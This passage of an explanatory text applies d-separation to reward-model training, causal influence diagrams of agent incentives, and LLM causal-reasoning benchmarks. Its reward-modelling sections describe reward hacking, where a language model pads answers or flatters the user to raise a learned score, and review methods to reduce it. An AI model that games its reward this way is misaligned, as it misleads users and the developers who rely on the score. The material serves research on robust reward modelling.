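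A sample can preserve sufficiency and still produce misleading scores. In the loan example, suppose the data include every default but only half of the repaid loans. Among people with high incomes, the repayment rate in the data is 82% in both groups, although the true rate is 90%. A model trained on these data would underestimate repayment by the same amount in each group, so it would satisfy sufficiency despite being miscalibrated.

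## Reward models, language models and agents' incentives

Researchers also use d-separation to train language models on flawed human judgements and to work out what information an AI system could benefit from. Others test whether language models can apply it themselves.

### What a reward model can learn by mistake

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which scores its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that

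P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. Raising the score without improving the answers is called reward hacking.

Testing the reward model on more human comparisons may not reveal the problem, because length predicts preference in those comparisons too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that are almost perfect on such tests but lead to poor behaviour once a system optimises them. Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, according to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025).

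### The graph behind RRM

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for robust reward model, used a causal graph to address this. It has six variables:

- X is the prompt, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two answers.
- S is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other.
- A is an artefact, such as a difference in length or formatting, that depends only on the answers.
- C is the human preference.

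X, Y₁ and Y₂ each have an arrow to S, Y₁ and Y₂ each have an arrow to A, and S has an arrow to C. In real data there may also be an arrow A → C. Without it, d-separation gives

A ⊥ C | S and A ⊥ C | {Y₁, Y₂}.

Every path from A to C ends with S → C, so S is a non-collider and conditioning on it blocks every path. Conditioning on both answers also blocks every path, because each one begins with A ← Y₁ or A ← Y₂. Adding arrows from the prompt to the answers changes neither result.

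Both independencies require only the Markov condition. Liu and colleagues also assume faithfulness, which they need to infer from these independencies that the arrow A → C is absent. For an artefact such as length, this inference fails for the independence given Y₁ and Y₂. Length is constant once we know the answers, so that independence holds even if people reward length directly. Only A ⊥ C | S can rule out the arrow, and nobody observes S. Liu and colleagues point out that if A and S were perfectly correlated, ordinary preference data could not be used to tell whether the arrow exists.

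### Swapping answers between prompts

They therefore add artificial comparisons. For each prompt, they borrow both answers from each of two other randomly chosen prompts. The resulting six answers form 15 pairs:

- One pair is the original comparison, which keeps its label.
- Eight pairs combine an answer to this prompt with a borrowed one, and the answer to this prompt wins.
- Six pairs consist of two borrowed answers, and the label is a tie.

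Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the original comparisons and answers to different prompts have similar lengths. The longer answer then wins about half of the eight mixed pairs, so always choosing it is right in (0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9 = 53% of the pairs that have a winner. In the data Liu and colleagues used, the longer answer won about 60% of the original comparisons.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. The researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

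RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows how often each reward model scored that answer higher.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

A language model trained with RRM won 52.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 after a correction for length, against 33.5% with the ordinary reward model. Its answers averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. But ODIN, which separates only length from quality, reached 48.3%, so most of the gain may come from that separation. Leaving out the ties made little difference (51.7%).

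The graph shows a limit of the method, which is that artefacts may depend on the prompt. For example, answers to a prompt may agree with an opinion the user has just expressed in it. Answers borrowed from other prompts do not address that opinion, so the mixed pairs would reward agreement. The labels also favour a harmful answer to a harmful question over a harmless but irrelevant one.

### Whether to condition on the preference

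Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead penalise dependence between the score and a named artefact, using the MMD penalty described earlier. In their graph, quality and the artefact both affect the preference:

quality → preference ← artefact.

The preference is a collider, so the part of an answer that the artefact does not affect is independent of the artefact. The paper also tests a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Under the paper's graph, this is a mistake because it conditions on the collider.

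Yet the conditional penalty worked much better than the unconditional one in an experiment on flattery. Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to preferred answers with probability 80% and to rejected ones with probability 20%. They then trained language models with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, 92.7% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 answers. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

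The way they constructed the data can explain this result. They added the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the graph for this experiment is

quality → preference → phrase.

Conditioning on the preference blocks this path, so the conditional penalty is correct here. Kaur and colleagues drew the same distinction between confounded attributes and attributes that the label causes.

Results on product and film reviews were mixed. The training data linked positive reviews to particular concepts, such as food or music. On film reviews that mentioned the concept, average accuracy was 73.9% with the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the unconditional penalty and 57.6% with the conditional one. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty did best, at 82.4%.

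### Later methods and their gains

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a causal graph which implies that the true reward is independent of an answer's spurious attributes given the question and the attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy and relevance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) require the reward model's score to be independent of non-causal features without conditioning on anything.

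Requiring a score to be unconditionally independent of length can be too strong. Suppose careful writers produce answers that are both more accurate and longer. The path accuracy ← care → length is then open, so a score that measures accuracy perfectly still depends on length. Conditioning on accuracy blocks the path between the score and length.

To impose their condition, Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to list the attributes that matter and to rewrite answers so that one attribute becomes better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. They also match pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. This method, Crome, does not require a list of artefacts. But their theoretical analysis assumes that changing a quality attribute does not change the spurious ones, and they acknowledge that this assumption can fail in practice. For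 example, making an answer clearer may also change its length.

Yang and colleagues split the reward model's internal representation into two parts. One part predicts the score. An opposing predictor is trained to recover the preference from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that makes this possible. This separates information that predicts preferences from information that does not. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the procedure does not guarantee that length ends up in the part not used for the score.

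The method nevertheless did well in their tests. They added a stock opening phrase mostly to preferred answers in the training data, but equally often to preferred and rejected answers in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered the method's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and an ordinary reward model's by 11.4. On mathematics problems from new sources, the method chose the better answer 85.6% of the time, and the ordinary model 83.0%.

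Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make the reward depend more on what the user wants. In their graph, the answer is affected by the prompt's intention and by an artefact assumed to be independent of it. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone, and use the reconstruction error when training the reward model. Answers that ignore the prompt should produce large errors. The independence assumption is doubtful when a prompt asks for a long essay, because length is then part of the intention rather than an independent artefact.

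Srivastava and colleagues and Lu and colleagues each retrained RRM on their own data. The table shows RewardBench accuracy, and its average weights the four categories equally. In the two Gemma-2 9B rows from Srivastava and colleagues, the reward model either compares two answers directly or scores each one separately.

| Study and base model | Average: ordinary / RRM / new | Safety: ordinary / RRM / new |
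|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B, direct comparison | 81.2 / 82.5 / 87.8 | 77.5 / 74.7 / 87.1 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B, separate scores | 79.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 | 69.3 / 73.1 / 84.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, 9B | 83.1 / 84.4 / 85.4 | 89.7 / 81.0 / 88.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2B | 75.5 / 75.5 / 76.6 | 83.2 / 68.9 / 79.1 |

Crome's gains over RRM come mainly from safety and reasoning. With separate scores, it was 3.3 points worse than RRM on difficult chat. Lu and colleagues report a larger gain for their 9B model, from 83.2% to 86.8%, when each comparison counts equally. However, RRM reached 85.9% on this measure and was slightly better than their method at 2B.

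Their method also lowered safety accuracy. A refusal looks off-topic to the decoder, although it may be the right response to a harmful request. They switch off the extra term in extreme cases, which only partly solves the problem. They add that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

These methods can reduce reliance on artefacts, but their gains over RRM in the table are about one to five points. All the results are for models with at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading language models.

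### Causal influence diagrams

Reward modelling concerns what a system learns to value. A causal influence diagram helps to analyse what a system that already has a goal would want to know or influence. It is a causal graph with three kinds of variables:

- **Chance nodes** are ordinary variables, such as the weather.
- **Decision nodes** are choices the agent makes. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that variable when it decides.
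- **Utility nodes** are the quantities the agent tries to maximise. They have no children.

A decision has no fixed equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that maps its observations to its actions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) introduced the use of causal influence diagrams to infer what AI systems have an incentive to observe or influence.

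The value of information of X for a decision D is the best expected utility the agent can achieve when it observes X, minus the best it can achieve when it does not. Suppose half of all days are wet, and a shop earns 100 if it opens on a dry day and loses 20 if it opens on a wet one. An owner who doesn't know the weather should always open, and earns 40 a day on average. Knowing the weather lets the owner stay closed on wet days, which raises the average to 50, so the value of information is 10.

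Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a criterion for diagrams with one decision, D. For any variable X that is not a descendant of D, the diagram admits value of information if and only if, after the arrow X → D is added where missing, X is d-connected to a utility node that descends from D, given D and everything else the agent observes.

Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades:

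race → school → education → grade → accuracy ← prediction.

The predictor observes the applicant's school and gender, and accuracy is the utility. Gender affects nothing except the prediction. We can check each variable in turn:

- **School:** the path school → education → grade → accuracy is open given the prediction and gender, so the school can have value.
- **Gender:** conditioning on the prediction blocks gender → prediction → accuracy. It opens the collider in gender → prediction ← school, but conditioning on the school blocks that path. Gender has no value.
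- **Race:** the school blocks race → school → education, so race adds nothing once the predictor knows the school. If the predictor did not observe the school, race could have value.

The best prediction may still respond to race, because race affects the school and the predictor uses the school. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. It disappears if neither the school nor race is an input.

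### Why the criterion needs no perfect map

If the criterion finds a d-separation, the Markov condition guarantees that X has no value in any model that fits the diagram, because once the agent has its other observations, X does not change the expected utility of any choice. If the criterion finds a d-connection, it guarantees only that X has value in at least one such model. This second guarantee is a completeness result, like those for d-separation itself, and does not assume that the actual system has a perfect map.

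Faithfulness does not imply that X has value in the actual system. Suppose the shop still earned 40 on wet days. Profit would depend on the weather, but the owner would open every day, so knowing the weather would have no value. Everitt and colleagues therefore could not derive their result from the completeness of d-separation, and had to construct a model in which observing X improves the agent's decisions.

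Here is a small model of this kind. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be hidden fair coins with values 0 and 1. X is a copy of Q₁, O records whether the two coins differ, and the agent earns 1 if it guesses Q₂ correctly:

X ← Q₁ → O ← Q₂ → U ← D.

If the agent observes only X or only O, it guesses correctly half the time. If it observes both, it always guesses correctly, so the value of observing X once it has observed O is 0.5. The criterion gives the right answer because knowing the collider O opens the path from X to U. The distribution is unfaithful, as in the earlier exclusive-or example, but the model is still enough to prove that the diagram admits value of information.

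### Several decisions

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the criterion to agents that make several decisions. They require the diagram to be soluble, which means that one can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing the rules followed at earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations satisfies this condition.

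The procedure removes any arrow into a decision if the arrow fails the one-decision criterion, then checks the remaining arrows again. The order of removal does not affect the result. An observation can have value if and only if its arrow remains at the end.

Suppose an assistant reads a report and writes a summary for a manager, who reads both and then makes a decision. The outcome depends on the decision and on the facts in the report. The summary adds nothing to what the manager learned from the report, so we remove the arrow from the summary to the manager. The assistant can then no longer affect the outcome, so we also remove the arrow from the report to the assistant. We remove the arrows in this order because the report appears useful to the assistant at the start, when the summary can still influence the manager and the report is connected to the outcome.

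The criterion does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. An agent that has to make the same choice twice can decide on both in advance, so remembering the first has no value, even though the arrow from the first choice to the second remains in the graph.

van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to an AI system that receives suggestions from a human who knows more about the goal. The arrow from each suggestion survives, so the system can have an incentive to use what the human tells it. Whether it does in a particular case depends on the probabilities and rewards, which the diagram leaves open.

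### Testing language models with d-separation

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses d-separation to generate Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 questions for language models. Each question lists which variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim follows. The claim counts as valid if it is true in every graph whose d-separations match the list.

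For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, we can infer that A causes C, because only a collider at C fits this pattern. If A and B are correlated but independent given C, we can't infer this, because a fork at C and chains through C in either direction all fit.

The answers rely on the perfect-map assumption and on the absence of hidden causes. For a question based on the earlier cancelling triangle, for instance, the answer key would label "C causes B" as valid, although B actually caused C. A language model that rejected the inference because effects can cancel would lose a mark for a defensible answer.

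The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 scored close to chance. Additional training raised one model's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false positives, to 95%, but *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) notes that the best trained model lost much of its accuracy on altered versions of the questions. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a companion benchmark, CLadder, with 10,112 yes-or-no questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and concludes that models were still unreliable. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A current model that can run code can call a d-separation function instead of working out the answer itself.

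### Do language models treat colliders correctly?

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 language models on the graph C₁ → E ← C₂. The prompts described two causes of an effect in economics, sociology or the weather, without giving any probabilities. The models estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely one variable was given others. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 48 university students.

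They looked for two patterns. The causes C₁ and C₂ should be independent when we know nothing about their effect E. Once we know that E occurred, learning that C₂ is present should make C₁ less likely, as with the mechanic's battery and starter. This second pattern is called explaining away.

Suppose C₁ and C₂ are each present half the time, each produces the effect with probability 80%, and other factors produce it with probability 10%. Given the effect, the probability of C₁ is 89% if C₂ is absent and 54% if C₂ is present. The difference, 0.35, is the amount of explaining away. D-separation does not determine the size or sign of this difference, which depend on how the causes combine. In this example, each cause can produce the effect by itself.

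Explaining away averaged about 0.1 among the students and was typically much stronger among the language models. Most models treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown, while the students tended to treat one cause as evidence about the other. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro showed none.

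Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings to test whether the models relied on familiar subject matter, and also inserted irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made them more likely to treat the causes as dependent, though still less likely than the students were. Asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight combinations of wording and instructions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent without step-by-step reasoning.

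Stronger explaining away is not necessarily more accurate, because the prompts did not specify the probabilities. Most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient for the effect, while the students allowed more for unstated causes. Allowing for unstated causes may well be better in practice, because a graph rarely includes every cause.
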